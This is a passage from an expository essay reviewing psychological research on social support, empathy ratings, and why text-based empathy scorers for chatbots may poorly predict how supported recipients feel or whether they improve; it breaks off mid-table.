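Uchino's *Understanding the Links Between Social Support and Physical Health* describes several studies in which people who received more practical help were more likely to die in the following years. Most of these studies adjusted for initial health and still found the link, which suggests that it wasn't simply because the people who received more help were sicker to begin with.

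That is evidence that need isn't the whole explanation, but a rough measure of health removes only part of the problem. If the researchers in the example can identify the two people with the worst troubles but can't tell the other four apart, they will still find that each extra act of support among those four goes with half a point more distress, even though it lowers distress by a full point.

Random assignment solves the problem because chance decides who gets help. Some randomized experiments have still found that help made people feel worse.

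### Help that people notice

Receiving help can make people feel incapable or indebted. Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) examined this possibility in a diary study of couples in which one person was preparing for a bar exam. Their partners reported many acts of support that the recipients did not. Recipients tended to be more anxious and depressed after days when they reported receiving emotional support. When the researchers controlled for recipients' reports, support that partners reported giving was associated with less depression in recipients. The researchers concluded that the most effective support was "invisible", meaning that the recipient did not notice it as support.

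Bolger and Amarel followed this up with three experiments in 2007, which Shrout, Bolger and colleagues (2009) describe in *The Effects of Daily Support Transactions During Acute Stress*. Students had to give an impromptu speech. In two experiments, a confederate posing as another student gave them practical advice, and in the third they received reassurance. Some got the help openly and others got it indirectly, so that they didn't take it as support. Open help left students more distressed than indirect help or none. The researchers found considerable evidence that open help made students feel less capable, but none that it made them compare themselves unfavourably with the helper.

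These experiments show that help can hurt when the recipient notices it, at least when it comes from a stranger who seems to doubt their ability. They don't show how often this happens between people who are close. To find out, Shrout and colleagues repeated the diary study with more than three times as many couples. They analysed reports from 312 examinees and 310 partners and did not find the original pattern.

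This time, when partners reported giving emotional support, examinees' moods were worse the next morning, with depressed mood 0.12 points higher and fatigue 0.16 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. Support that examinees reported receiving had no significant link with the next morning's mood, but it was associated with slightly less anger and slightly more energy on the same day. The researchers, some of whom had run the first study, withdrew their simple message that unnoticed emotional support is best.

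The failure to replicate also weakens an earlier defence of the diary findings. Simulations had suggested that a shared cause, such as a bad day that causes both distress and support, was unlikely to explain effects as large as those in the first studies, but the bigger study did not find effects that large. The need for support could easily explain some of the new results. A partner who sees that the examinee has had a terrible afternoon will probably offer comfort, and the examinee may still wake up miserable. The next-morning analysis adjusted for mood at the start of the previous day, but not for what happened after that.

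Support can have good and bad effects on the same person at the same time. Gleason, Iida and colleagues (2008), who used the same larger set of diaries, found that on days when people received support, they generally felt closer to their partner but also had more negative moods. People varied widely around these averages. Some only felt closer, others only had worse moods, and a number experienced both. Ruth could be glad of her friend's offer and also ashamed that she needs someone to take her to see her mother. A single rating of how supported she felt would not record both reactions.

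Receiving support may help more when the recipient also gives it. In Shrout and colleagues' analysis of same-day moods, receiving emotional support was associated with a larger reduction in anger and fatigue on days when the examinee had also supported the partner. People who confide in a chatbot have no obvious way to support it in return, though they may not feel they owe it anything.

### Help that doesn't match the need

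Help may also do little good because it isn't what the person needs. The helper's feelings may be a poor guide to whether it is, since giving help can be rewarding in itself. Berli, Schwaninger and Scholz (2021), in *We Feel Good*, collected two weeks of diaries from 99 couples who wanted to exercise more. People reported better moods and more satisfaction with the relationship on days when they gave their partner more encouragement or practical help than usual.

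In *The Paradox of Received Social Support*, Maisel and Gable (2009) tested whether support helps only when it responds to the recipient's needs. Sixty-seven couples kept diaries for 14 days. People who had told their partner about a bad event rated how much the partner had understood them, valued their abilities and opinions, and made them feel cared for. The partner also rated the exchange, for example by saying how hard they had tried to understand. These ratings measured what the researchers called responsiveness.

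They then compared days when only one of the two reported any support with days when neither reported sharing a trouble. The differences below are on five-point scales:

| Outcome for the recipient | Who reported the support | Low responsiveness | High responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Recipient only | +0.28 | +0.02 |
| Sadness | Partner only | +0.14 | −0.01 |
| Feeling connected to the partner | Recipient only | −0.48 | +0.17 |
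| Feeling connected to the partner | Partner only | −0.23 | +0.06 |

Poorly responsive support was associated with more sadness and less connection, whether or not the recipient noticed it. Responsive support that the recipient noticed was associated with more connection and about the same sadness as on days without a shared trouble. The sadness result is better than it may seem, because people who had just told their partner about a bad event would normally be sadder than people who probably had nothing to tell.

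One objection is that a sad person may judge the same reply more harshly. Maisel and Gable found that people's mood the day before did not predict how responsive they thought their partner was, but a bad mood that began the same day could still have lowered the rating. This is a weaker explanation for the days when only the partner reported support, because different people rated responsiveness and sadness. Even on those days, serious troubles may be harder to respond to well, so they could cause both the poor response and the sadness.

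Experiments partly protect against this. In two experiments by Fu (2019), people generally had better outcomes when the support they received matched what they wanted. Shu, Bolger and Ochsner (2021), in *Social Emotion Regulation Strategies Are Differentially Helpful for Anxiety and Sadness*, argue that the right kind of help depends on the person's emotion. Help with changing the situation might benefit an anxious person more than a sad one.

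Feeling understood may also not be enough. Across eight studies, *Regulatory Effectiveness of Social Support* examined support that helps people understand their situation and feel able to manage it. This quality was a better predictor than responsiveness of outcomes related to managing one's feelings and behaviour. People who received more of it before a stressful speech were more motivated to do well, and the more motivated people gave better speeches.

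A mismatch between the help people get and the help they need is a plausible reason for the loose link between received and perceived support, since the ISSB counts a lift whether or not the person wanted one. But this explanation becomes circular if researchers decide that help matched the need because it worked. To test it, they have to find out what people want before the help arrives. Haber and colleagues could not check whether a better match raises the correlation of 0.35, because most of the studies they pooled had not measured how well the help matched the need.

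### A belief that outlasts the help

Perceived support may also depend on a person's general outlook. Uchino describes it as fairly stable, even when people's social circumstances change, and traces some of it to early family life. In one study, medical students who reported being closer to their parents said thirty years later that they had more close contacts they could turn to. People with high perceived support also tend to be more optimistic and outgoing, and less hostile and less lonely.

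If Ruth has expected people to be kind since she was a child, one month of help or neglect may not change her ISEL answers much. She may also interpret a curt text more generously than someone who expects to be let down. Her perceived support would then partly reflect how she sees people, which would help explain why others' acts account for so little of it.

But Ruth's confidence might stay the same for ten years because she has had the same dependable friend for ten years, so its stability doesn't prove that the belief is only in her head. Personality also doesn't seem to explain the link between perceived support and health, since Uchino cites several studies in which the link with physical measures remained after the researchers controlled for personality. Haber and colleagues also mention a rigorous study in which increasing the support around people raised their perceived support, although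 several other attempts failed.

Beliefs about support may also develop from particular exchanges. Maisel and Gable suggest that a partner's responses to everyday disclosures gradually create a general sense that the partner is responsive. If so, acts matter a good deal, but a count of last month's acts would miss most of the exchanges that shaped the belief.

### What a text score inherits

An empathy score rates enacted support, or at least the words in it, so the problems of need, visibility and matching also apply to the score.

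Confounding by need would affect any attempt to validate a scorer with support forum records. If the most desperate posts attract the warmest replies, high scores may go with worse moods a week later, even if warm replies help. If strangers avoid desperate posts because they don't know what to say, warm replies look more helpful than they are. Severity causes a similar problem in therapy data. Suh and colleagues avoided it in their comparison of chatbots by randomly assigning people to them.

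Scoring can also favor replies that make help more noticeable. EPITOME rewards stated feelings, so "I'm so sorry you're going through this" scores higher than a reply that treats Ruth as a capable person with a practical problem. The sympathy may comfort her or make her feel pitiable. The failed replication leaves little basis for estimating how common it is to feel pitiable, but a scorer that gives more points for more explicit sympathy cannot detect that reaction.

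The matching problem is probably the most serious, because the evidence for it is better and scorers have little information about need. The reply alone doesn't show whether Ruth wants comfort, advice or a lift. A scorer that also reads her post has the line "can't make myself go in", but she didn't write what she wanted anyone to do about it.

A recipient's stable outlook affects their rating. In SENSE-7, some users consistently rated more generously than others, so ratings do seem to depend partly on the person giving them. Some of the remaining variation depends on the particular pair of people rather than on either person's outlook.

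### Why 0.35 is the wrong figure for a scorer

Haber and colleagues' correlation implies that supportive acts explain only 12 per cent of perceived support, but this doesn't limit how much of felt support a score for supportive wording could explain. Perceived support is a general belief about one's relationships, while felt support concerns a single exchange. A reply could completely determine how supported Ruth feels tonight and still barely change what she believes about her friends in general.

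A small model shows how far apart the two links can be. Suppose that people's feelings after each exchange depend entirely on the quality of the reply, so that quality predicts felt support perfectly, with an *r* of 1. Suppose also that their general belief is the average of how supported they felt in their last 50 important exchanges, and that the quality of one exchange doesn't predict the quality of the next. If an inventory captures the quality of only the latest six, its total will correlate with the belief, across many people, at

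√(6/50) ≈ 0.35.

The model uses 50 and 6 because they reproduce Haber and colleagues' figure, and real beliefs don't form by simple averaging. But it shows that a correlation of 0.35 between acts and beliefs can occur even when each act is perfectly linked to the feeling it produces. In the same model, the quality of a single reply correlates with the general belief at only √(1/50), or 0.14.

The 0.35 figure is equally compatible with no link between a reply's wording and how supported people feel. Cheerful people might remember more acts of help and also expect more help in future. The two questionnaires would then agree to some extent even if wording made no difference to how anyone felt. So the figure sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for how well a scorer could predict how supported people feel.

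The measures of help also differ. The ISSB counts how often supportive acts happened, whereas a scorer grades how well one reply is worded. ISSB answers come from the recipient, who was there and knows the helper, while a score comes from an onlooker. The first difference might make a scorer better at predicting felt support than the ISSB is at predicting perceived support, and the second might make it worse. Research on questionnaires can't establish which effect is larger. Direct comparisons, such as GPT-4o's correlation of about 0.37 with users' ratings in SENSE-7, are much better evidence. Their similarity to Haber and colleagues' figure is a coincidence.

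The distinction also affects which questions a developer should ask users. If a company gives users the ISEL before and after they try a new chatbot, their answers may hardly change, even if every reply comforted them. Statements like those in Maisel and Gable's diaries, such as "My partner understood me" and "My partner made me feel cared for", are much closer to what a scorer is supposed to predict, as long as people respond to them about one particular conversation.

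## Support that depends on who gives it and who receives it

How supportive a person seems depends partly on who is judging. Psychologists have estimated the size of this effect by asking several people to rate the same helpers.

### Three carers and three volunteers

Suppose Ruth joins a carers' group. She and two other members, Amir and Joan, rate how supportive they find the same three volunteers, on a scale from 0 to 10:

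| | Carol | Dev | Ellen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Amir | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Joan | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Ruth is a generous rater and Joan a harsh one. The volunteers' averages differ a little too, with Carol at 6 and Ellen at 4. But these averages don't explain most of the table. Ruth's ratings are 2 points above the overall average and Dev's average is exactly 5, so we would expect her to give him a 7. She gives him a 10, and the extra 3 points are particular to the two of them. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, calculates this pair effect as

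rating − rater's average − helper's average + overall average,

which here is 10 − 7 − 5 + 5 = 3.

We can measure the variation in the ratings by squaring each rating's distance from 5 and adding up the results, which gives 84. Differences between the raters' averages account for 24 of this (29 per cent), differences between the volunteers' averages for 6 (7 per cent), and pair effects for the other 54 (64 per cent). Carol has the highest average, but only Amir rates her highest. Ruth prefers Dev, and Joan prefers Ellen and gives Carol a 1.

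Real ratings split in much the same way. In a meta-analysis that Lakey reports, 62 per cent of the variance in rated supportiveness was specific to the pair, and 27 per cent reflected the rater's general tendency to find people supportive. Only 7 per cent reflected agreement that some helpers were more supportive than others. Studies of this kind have asked doctoral students to rate faculty members, young athletes to rate coaches, medical residents to rate mentors, and marines, college roommates or family members to rate one another.

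Researchers estimate these shares with methods that allow for the number of raters, and they need far more data than a table of nine ratings. They also have to separate real pair effects from passing moods, which takes more than one rating. In two of the three student samples in *Perceived and Capitalization Support Are Substantially Similar* (Shorey and Lakey, 2011), students rated their mother, father and closest peer twice, a week apart. A student who had quarrelled with her mother on the morning of the first rating could therefore rate her again.

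### The ceiling on a score

Imagine a scorer that perfectly captures what everyone agrees on about a helper and nothing else. We can treat each person's rating as the sum of several uncorrelated parts: the rater's general tendency, the agreed supportiveness of the helper, the pair effect and a remainder. The score has only the agreed part in common with the rating. If that part has variance *V* and the ratings have total variance *T*, the correlation between score and rating is

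*r* = *V* / (√*V* × √*T*) = √(*V* / *T*).

With *V* / *T* at 0.07, the correlation is about 0.26. The same formula gives the ceiling for scores that capture more:

| What the score captures | Share of variance | Highest possible *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed supportiveness only | 7% | 0.26 |
| Agreed supportiveness and the rater's general tendency | 34% | 0.58 |
| Agreed supportiveness and everything particular to the pair | 69% | 0.83 |
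| All three | 96% | 0.98 |

The ceiling of 0.58 is less useful than it looks. A company could learn that Ruth is a generous rater and add 2 points to every score it predicts for her. This would make its predictions more accurate, but it wouldn't help the company choose between two replies to her, because both would get the same 2 points.

The ceiling of 0.26 also applies only to individual ratings. If 100 different people rated each helper, the raters' general tendencies and pair effects would largely cancel out, and a score for agreed supportiveness could correlate with the helpers' average ratings at about 0.94. But a company that chose a chatbot by these averages would choose the equivalent of Carol, who is the worst choice for Joan despite having the best average.

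### From people to single messages

These ceilings come from ratings of people, most of whom the rater already knew, rather than ratings of single messages. They also depend on which helpers a study includes. Most coaches, mentors and friends are probably fairly supportive, so raters have few clear differences to agree on. If the carers' group included a volunteer who was rude to everyone, the agreed share would rise.

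A transcript can also contain some details specific to the relationship between two people. "He did two Christmases in four years" shows that the friend knows the family's history and is on Ruth's side, and an LLM judge could use that. In SENSE-7, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of about 0.37 with users' ratings, which is higher than 0.26. Either the conversations revealed something about the individual users, or people agree more about conversations than about friends.

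Readers seem to agree more about single messages. In the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 participants each read five texts advising a friend who faced a possible break-up, and rated them for overall quality and three aspects of empathy. Differences between texts accounted for 19 to 22 per cent of the variance in ratings, and differences between raters for 27 to 32 per cent. By the formula above, a scorer that captured only the quality that raters agreed on could reach an *r* of about 0.43 to 0.46. The true ceiling would be slightly higher, because these shares leave out the average difference between human and AI texts.

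That is much better than 0.26, but about half the variance remains unexplained. The analysis did not separate random noise from the reactions of particular readers to particular texts. The raters were also onlookers who had the same few situations in mind. Recipients would probably agree less, because each reads the reply with their own trouble in mind.

But pair effects don't require years of friendship. Lakey describes laboratory studies in which people had several conversations with the same set of supporters. When a supporter put someone in an unusually good mood, that person also rated the supporter as unusually helpful, compared with both their own ratings of other supporters and other people's ratings of that supporter.

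### Relational regulation theory

In 2011, Brian Lakey and Edward Orehek proposed relational regulation theory to explain these pair effects. They were responding to the usual view that support works by helping people cope with stress. On that view, advice and reassurance protect people when something bad happens, and perceived support comes from having been helped effectively in the past.

Shorey and Lakey list several problems with this. People with high perceived support tend to feel better whether or not they are under stress, and studies often fail to replicate the extra protection it is supposed to give during stress. There is also too little evidence that better coping explains the link between support and wellbeing. Finally, acts of support correlate only modestly with perceived support, as Haber and colleagues found.

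According to relational regulation theory, people manage their moods, thoughts and actions mainly through ordinary conversation and shared activities. *Exploring relationships between college students' social networks, social support, and mental health* cites two examples from the original article, watching TV and listening to music. In the theory, people come to see someone as supportive when that person's company regularly helps them manage how they feel, think and act. Lakey (2014), in *Relational regulation theory*, says that which people and interactions help is mostly a matter of personal taste, which would explain why raters agree so little.

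Shorey and Lakey tested one consequence of the theory with 356 students. Believing that your father would help in a crisis should go with believing that he would be delighted by your good news if both beliefs come from everyday interaction, but the two should be quite separate if perceived support is about coping. The students' ratings of the two were closely related, and the ratings overlapped in their links to how the students felt around each person.

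This fits the theory, but a student who adores her father may rate him highly on everything. Lakey acknowledges another weakness of the design in his later review. Only siblings share a father, so researchers can't tell whether a father suits his daughter unusually well or would seem supportive to anyone.

Supportive acts may also matter more than the theory suggests. In *Enacted Support's Links to Negative Affect and Perceived Support*, Lakey, Orehek and colleagues separated people's general tendencies from their reactions to particular partners. People who typically received more help also typically felt worse. But among one person's partners, more help was linked to less negative feeling and strongly linked to perceived support. The modest correlation in Haber and colleagues' meta-analysis may therefore partly result from mixing the two patterns. Shorey and Lakey reply that the acts still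 could not account for the link between perceived support and good moods.

Observers' records of support could help settle this. In *One-size-fits-all or friend-specific?*, Alsayed Hasan, Jiwa and colleagues paired each friend with several others and coded how they supported one another in laboratory conversations. They suggest checking whether perceived and enacted support match better when researchers compare only the part specific to each friendship. Their participants mostly discussed minor problems, so the answer might differ for someone in Ruth's position.

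A more basic objection is that "personal taste" may only be a name for variance that nobody has explained. Lakey complains that researchers keep finding large pair effects without getting any further. He and Lutz went further by giving participants descriptions of more than 100 possible helpers. Participants differed in how much weight they gave each personality trait when judging how supportive a helper would be. If Ruth cares most about reliability and Joan about openness, they can disagree about Dev even when they see him the same way. This difference in weighting partly explains what "taste" is, although participants judged only written descriptions.

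If the theory is right, Ruth's confidence in her friend comes largely from evenings in front of the television, which people wouldn't normally score for empathy. The wording of her friend's reply could still make a big difference to how supported she feels on the night she asks for help, because the theory is about the link between perceived support and mental health, not the effect of a particular reply.

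### The same reply under two labels

*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* notes that the same phrase can validate someone in one context and sound patronising in another. To measure such differences, researchers need to keep the wording the same and vary something else. Several have done this by varying whether recipients think a reply came from a person or a machine.

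For *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked participants to record a description of a complicated situation in their own lives. Either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another participant wrote a reply intended to make them feel understood, and the researchers kept the two kinds of reply to a similar length. The original participants then read their reply under a label, true for some and false for others, that said it came from Bing Chat or from a person. About 455 people rated how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for.

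cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course, reanalyzes the public data. It reports partial eta squared, the share of variance one factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain. For feeling heard, this was 0.063 for the label and 0.047 for who had actually written the reply. The two effects did not interact, so an AI label made people feel less heard by the same amount whether a human or a chatbot had written the reply.

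These small shares correspond to noticeable differences in the averages. If the groups were about equal in size, the AI label lowered ratings by about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale, and having a chatbot write the reply raised them by about 0.6. With honest labels, the two effects nearly cancel out, so people would feel about equally heard by a chatbot and by a person. A score based only on the text would reflect the chatbot's better wording but not the loss from the label, so it would show an advantage that users who knew they were talking to a chatbot would not feel.

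Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found a similar penalty across nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. Some believed the reply came from an AI and others believed it came from another participant, but an AI wrote every reply. The replies differed from person to person, but random assignment made them alike on average under the two labels. People who believed a person had written to them rated the reply as more empathic (Cohen's *d* = 0.34, much the same measure as Hedges' *g*). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person in the "human" group would give a higher rating than one in the "AI" group about 60% of the time.

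Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this experiment with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 272 participants after exclusions. The effect was 0.47, with a margin of error of about 0.24 either way at this sample size. The result agrees with the original but doesn't show that the penalty has grown.

### What people discount

The label seems to affect feelings of closeness and care more than judgements of accuracy. In the reanalysis of Yin and colleagues' data, the label explained 8 per cent of the variance in how connected people felt to the responder, but only 1.5 per cent in how accurately they thought the reply captured what they said. Zhao found statistically significant differences in how much the writer seemed to share participants' feelings and care about them, but a smaller, non-significant difference in how well the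 writer seemed to understand them. Rubin and colleagues also report that the penalty came mainly from replies that emphasised emotional sharing and care.

This is a problem for EPITOME, which gives "I feel really sad for you" its top score for emotional reaction. When users know they are talking to a chatbot, they are most likely to discount this kind of sentence. A company that tuned its chatbot on this score could make it write more of them.

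One explanation for the penalty, in the Association for Psychological Science's article on AI empathy, is that people value empathy partly because the listener gives up time and energy, which a chatbot doesn't. Ruth's friend is offering to spend Thursday driving her to the care home. The words "I'm driving you Thursday" would be worthless from a chatbot, but a text scorer would have to give them the same mark whoever sent them.

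Recipients may also respond differently to a reply if they suspect that AI helped write it. Rubin and colleagues' participants found replies less empathic and less supportive when they believed that the person writing to them had used AI. Zhao found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated advice as more empathic when its label named a human author instead of an AI (*d* = 0.27). They rated advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI no more empathic than advice labelled as AI alone. Tools such as HAILEY, which suggests sentences to peer supporters, could therefore raise a reply's empathy score while making it feel less empathic to recipients who guess that AI was involved.

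Onlookers don't always rate support lower when it is labelled as AI. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, AI-written advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 for quality under a human label and 3.91 under an AI label. The difference was in the expected direction, but the overall effect of the label did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found that people reading replies to someone else's troubles still preferred the AI replies when they knew whether a person or an AI had written them.

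Whether the writer cares may matter less to people when the trouble is someone else's. That can't be the whole explanation, because the readers of the medical advice did show a penalty, and the studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question. If recipients do react more strongly than onlookers, having onlookers rate the text again with a label added would still underestimate the penalty.

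People can also rate an AI's empathy highly without wanting to receive it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people tend to choose a person when they have the choice, as they do outside the laboratory. Most earlier studies assigned participants to a human or an AI.

### When sympathy suits one person and not another

Recipients' beliefs about themselves may also change the effect of a reply. *Dependent, but not Perfectionistic, Dysfunctional Attitudes Predict Worsened Mood and Appraisals* followed 29 couples who kept diaries for 21 days. Participants first filled in a questionnaire that included dependent attitudes, such as "My happiness depends more on other people than it does on me". Whenever they had a meaningful conversation with their partner, they rated how far the partner had understood them, validated their feelings and wanted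 to help. These ratings are close to what this field calls felt empathy.

For people whose dependency was one standard deviation above average, each extra point of support on the five-point scale was associated with next-day scores that were 0.15 points higher for depressed mood, 0.13 points lower for general wellbeing, and 0.15 points lower for feeling loved and supported. For people one standard deviation below average, the estimates went in the opposite direction but could easily have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that someone who badly needs a partner's approval may worry after a supportive talk about what the partner now thinks of them.

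This was a diary study, not an experiment, so it can't show that the support caused the worse moods. The most obvious alternative, that bad days brought both more support and worse moods, seems less likely because the analysis adjusted for recent stress and the previous day's mood, and participants reported less support when they were under more stress. A stronger reason for caution is the study's small size, with only 217 conversations among 56 people. The researchers also found no such pattern when they used the full attitude questionnaire, as they had originally planned, or its questions about perfectionism.

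If the finding holds up, an empathy scorer could perfectly predict how understood a dependent person felt and still be misleading about how they would feel the next day. It would give a warm reply the same score no matter who received it, although the reply might help one person and unsettle another.

### Adding history and identity

Besides the text of a reply, a company that runs a chatbot knows that the reply came from a chatbot, and it may have months of conversations with the same user. Adding this information to a scorer should help, but more for some purposes than for others.

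Scores can be adjusted more easily for who gives support than for who receives it. In Yin and colleagues' data, the effect of the label did not depend on who wrote the reply, so subtracting about 0.7 points from the score of every reply labeled as AI would have corrected the average comparison between humans and chatbots. This wouldn't help a company choose between two chatbots, since both would lose the same amount. The size of the penalty probably varies between groups of users and may change as people get used to AI, so someone would have to keep measuring it with recipients. The scorer would also need to know who recipients think wrote the reply, which doesn't always match the label. Labeling a writer as human also leaves out their relationship with the recipient, such as whether they are old friends.

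A pair's conversation history could in principle help more, because so much of the variance is particular to the pair. If it let a scorer capture a third of that variance as well as all of the agreed part, the ceiling would rise from 0.26 to about 0.53. None of these studies shows how much a log of old conversations would recover.

Lakey warns that sorting people into types has a poor record. Psychologists once predicted that dependent people would become depressed after trouble in relationships and self-critical people after failures, but the findings did not replicate well. A developer who read the diary study could run into the same problem by having a chatbot offer less sympathy to anyone who seemed dependent. Real differences between people may not follow the categories that researchers choose, and a scorer that relied on the wrong categories would miss those differences.

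Recipients' own reactions look more promising. In another study Lakey describes, people talked briefly with each of several strangers, and their reactions predicted which strangers they would find unusually supportive weeks and months later. Predicting reactions to someone new is harder. Lakey suggests working out how much weight each recipient gives to different traits, much as the music service Pandora seems to do with songs, and applying those weights to a description of the new helper. But agreement among observers typically accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variance in their ratings of someone's personality, so the description may not match the person the recipient gets to know.

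In one way, chatbots make it easier to learn which kind of support helps a particular person, because the same user can try many styles of reply. But the user has to say which replies helped. Months of unrated conversations with a grieving user would mostly show what she talks about, while a few dozen replies that she had rated might show whether she prefers a practical suggestion or a paragraph about her grief.

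## Wellbeing afterwards: do empathy scores predict improvement?

A company could know which replies made Ruth feel supported without knowing whether they left her better off a month later. Psychotherapy researchers have spent decades studying the link between feeling supported and later improvement, because they can compare how clients are doing before and after treatment.

### Therapists' empathy and clients' progress

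*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients. Therapists' empathy correlated with the outcome of therapy at 0.28 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33), which means it accounted for about 8 per cent of the variance in outcomes. In randomly chosen pairs of clients, the one with the more empathic therapist would do better about 59 times in 100.

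The correlation depends partly on who rates the empathy. In their 2011 analysis of 59 samples, Elliott and colleagues compared four kinds of measure:

| Measure of empathy | Sets of results | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' ratings of the therapist | 38 | 0.32 |
| Outside observers' ratings | 27 | 0.25 |
| Therapists' ratings of themselves | 11 | 0.20 |
| Empathic accuracy | 5 | 0.08 |

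Clients' ratings had the highest correlation with outcome, as Barrett-Lennard would have expected, but the difference between clients' and observers' ratings was not statistically significant. Empathic accuracy is how well therapists can predict a client's own answers to, say, a list of symptoms. Its correlation with outcome was indistinguishable from zero, though this finding rests on only five sets of results. Reading a client's emotions correctly during a session may matter more. In *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions* (2019), clients reported more symptoms at the next session when their therapists had misjudged their emotions.

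The 0.25 correlation between outcome and observers' empathy ratings, which empathy scorers learn to copy, is probably too high as a guide to whether people get better. "Outcome" in the 2011 analysis included not only changes in symptoms but also satisfaction with therapy and ratings of progress after a session. A client who likes her therapist will tend to say both that the therapist understands her and that she is satisfied. Elliott and colleagues found slightly stronger correlations for broad measures such as satisfaction, and they acknowledge that these measures begin to overlap with empathy itself. They also included only published studies, and researchers may be less likely to publish a disappointing result.

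The correlations don't show whether empathy or improvement came first. A client who is already recovering may find her therapist more understanding, and when a session goes well because the client had a good week, an observer may credit the therapist.

Results also varied widely around the average. In the 2011 analysis, about 73 per cent of the variation between samples reflected real differences rather than chance. Empathy seemed to matter more when therapists were less experienced, which would be relevant to untrained peer supporters, but this pattern was not statistically significant when the researchers counted each study once.

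### Counting reflections

A reflection restates what a client said or meant. For example, "It sounds as if you're carrying grief and guilt at the same time" is a reflection that EPITOME would score as an interpretation. Counting reflections is easier than judging empathy, so they are a natural thing for software to measure.

Empathic reflections are almost uncorrelated with how well clients do. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients and found an overall correlation of about 0.02. For outcomes after therapy, the correlation was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.13. Reflections did no better at predicting what clients said next or how they rated the session. Reflections that added a guess about something the client had only implied were no more effective than simple ones.

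When a study reported only that a result was not significant, the researchers entered it as a correlation of exactly 0. This pulls these figures towards zero, which could hide a small benefit or a small harm, and it makes the studies look more alike than they are. But an earlier review that tallied the results of 14 studies was no more encouraging. Eight studies found no association between reflections and outcome, five found a negative one and one found a positive one.

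The contrast with 0.28 is most likely because the empathy ratings are judgements of how well a therapist understood the client, whereas the reflection counts record only how often the therapist tried to. In an example from the 2023 paper, a therapist guessed at what lay behind the feelings of failure of a client given the name Paula. Paula was silent, sighed heavily, paused for almost nine seconds and then said "no". Near the end of her therapy, the therapist summed up what Paula had just said as finding a balance between standing up for herself and being too aggressive, and Paula agreed. Both of the therapist's responses add equally to a reflection count. EPITOME's classifier could easily score them the same too, because its input includes the helper's words and the message before them but not the client's reaction.

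Therapists may also reflect more when a client is stuck. If so, reflections would be more common in difficult sessions, and their benefits would be hard to see. Much of the research concerned motivational interviewing for drug and alcohol problems, so the result may not apply to someone like Ruth, who wants comfort more than a change of habits.

### Machine ratings of 610 clients' therapy

Goldberg and colleagues had used therapy transcripts to predict how clients felt about their therapists. Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues then studied clients' symptoms in *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*. They analysed 2,974 recorded sessions between 610 clients and 48 therapists at a university counselling centre. Software transcribed the sessions, identified the therapists' open questions and reflections, and gave each session an empathy score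 from 1 to 5, imitating trained coders. Clients reported their symptoms at intake and at later sessions. Their average distress fell from 1.88 to 1.26 on an index from 0 to 4.

The researchers asked whether therapists with higher average scores had clients who did better, and whether, among a single therapist's clients, those who got more empathy did better. The table gives standardised coefficients, adjusted for distress at intake. Each is the expected difference in final distress, in standard deviations, for each extra standard deviation of a skill. Negative numbers mean less distress at the end.

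| Skill | Between therapists | Among one therapist's clients |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy score | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.03) |
| Share of open questions | −0.08 (−0.16 to −0.004) | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |
| Share of reflections | −0.09 (−0.17 to −0.01) | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) |

The empathy score did not predict improvement in either comparison. The confidence intervals include correlations up to 0.10, well below the 0.25 for human observers' ratings. Poor measurement probably explains some of the gap, since the software got about 30 per cent of the words wrong. But even if its scores were half as reliable as observers' ratings, a correlation of 0.25 would fall only to about 0.18.

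The narrow range of empathy scores may have done more to obscure a link with improvement. The scores averaged 3.86 with a standard deviation of only 0.33, so the software rated most clients' therapists as fairly good. A service with some cold or confrontational counsellors might show a clearer link.

Zhang and colleagues also give reasons to doubt the human figure. Two earlier meta-analyses of observers' ratings, made with coding systems like the one behind this software, found no significant link between empathy and symptom reduction. In the 2018 meta-analysis, studies with more clients tended to find weaker correlations, as you would expect if small studies are published mainly when their results are striking.

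Therapists who asked more open questions or made more reflections had clients who improved slightly more. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero, and the researchers tested six associations without registering their plan in advance, so one or both results could be due to chance. The figure for reflections is consistent with the 2023 meta-analysis, whose confidence interval extends to 0.13. But clients who got more reflections than the same therapist's other clients did no better. Therapists who reflect a lot may get better results because they are good at other things, in which case adding reflections to a chatbot's replies wouldn't help.

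Four of the eight researchers own shares in Lyssn, a company that develops software for evaluating therapy. This gives them a financial reason to prefer positive results, so their finding of no link between empathy and improvement is more believable. The same reasoning doesn't support the positive results for the other two skills.

### Satisfaction is easier to predict than symptoms

A much larger study comes from the messaging service Talkspace, where clients and licensed therapists write to each other. Imel, Tanana and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning*, analysed over 20 million messages involving 166,644 clients and 4,973 therapists. A language model sorted the messages by what the therapist was doing and what the conversation was about. The researchers then tested how well all these categories together predicted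 three outcomes. They report the multiple correlation, or *R*, which is the correlation between an outcome and the best weighted combination of the predictors:

| Outcome | Multiple *R* | Variance explained |
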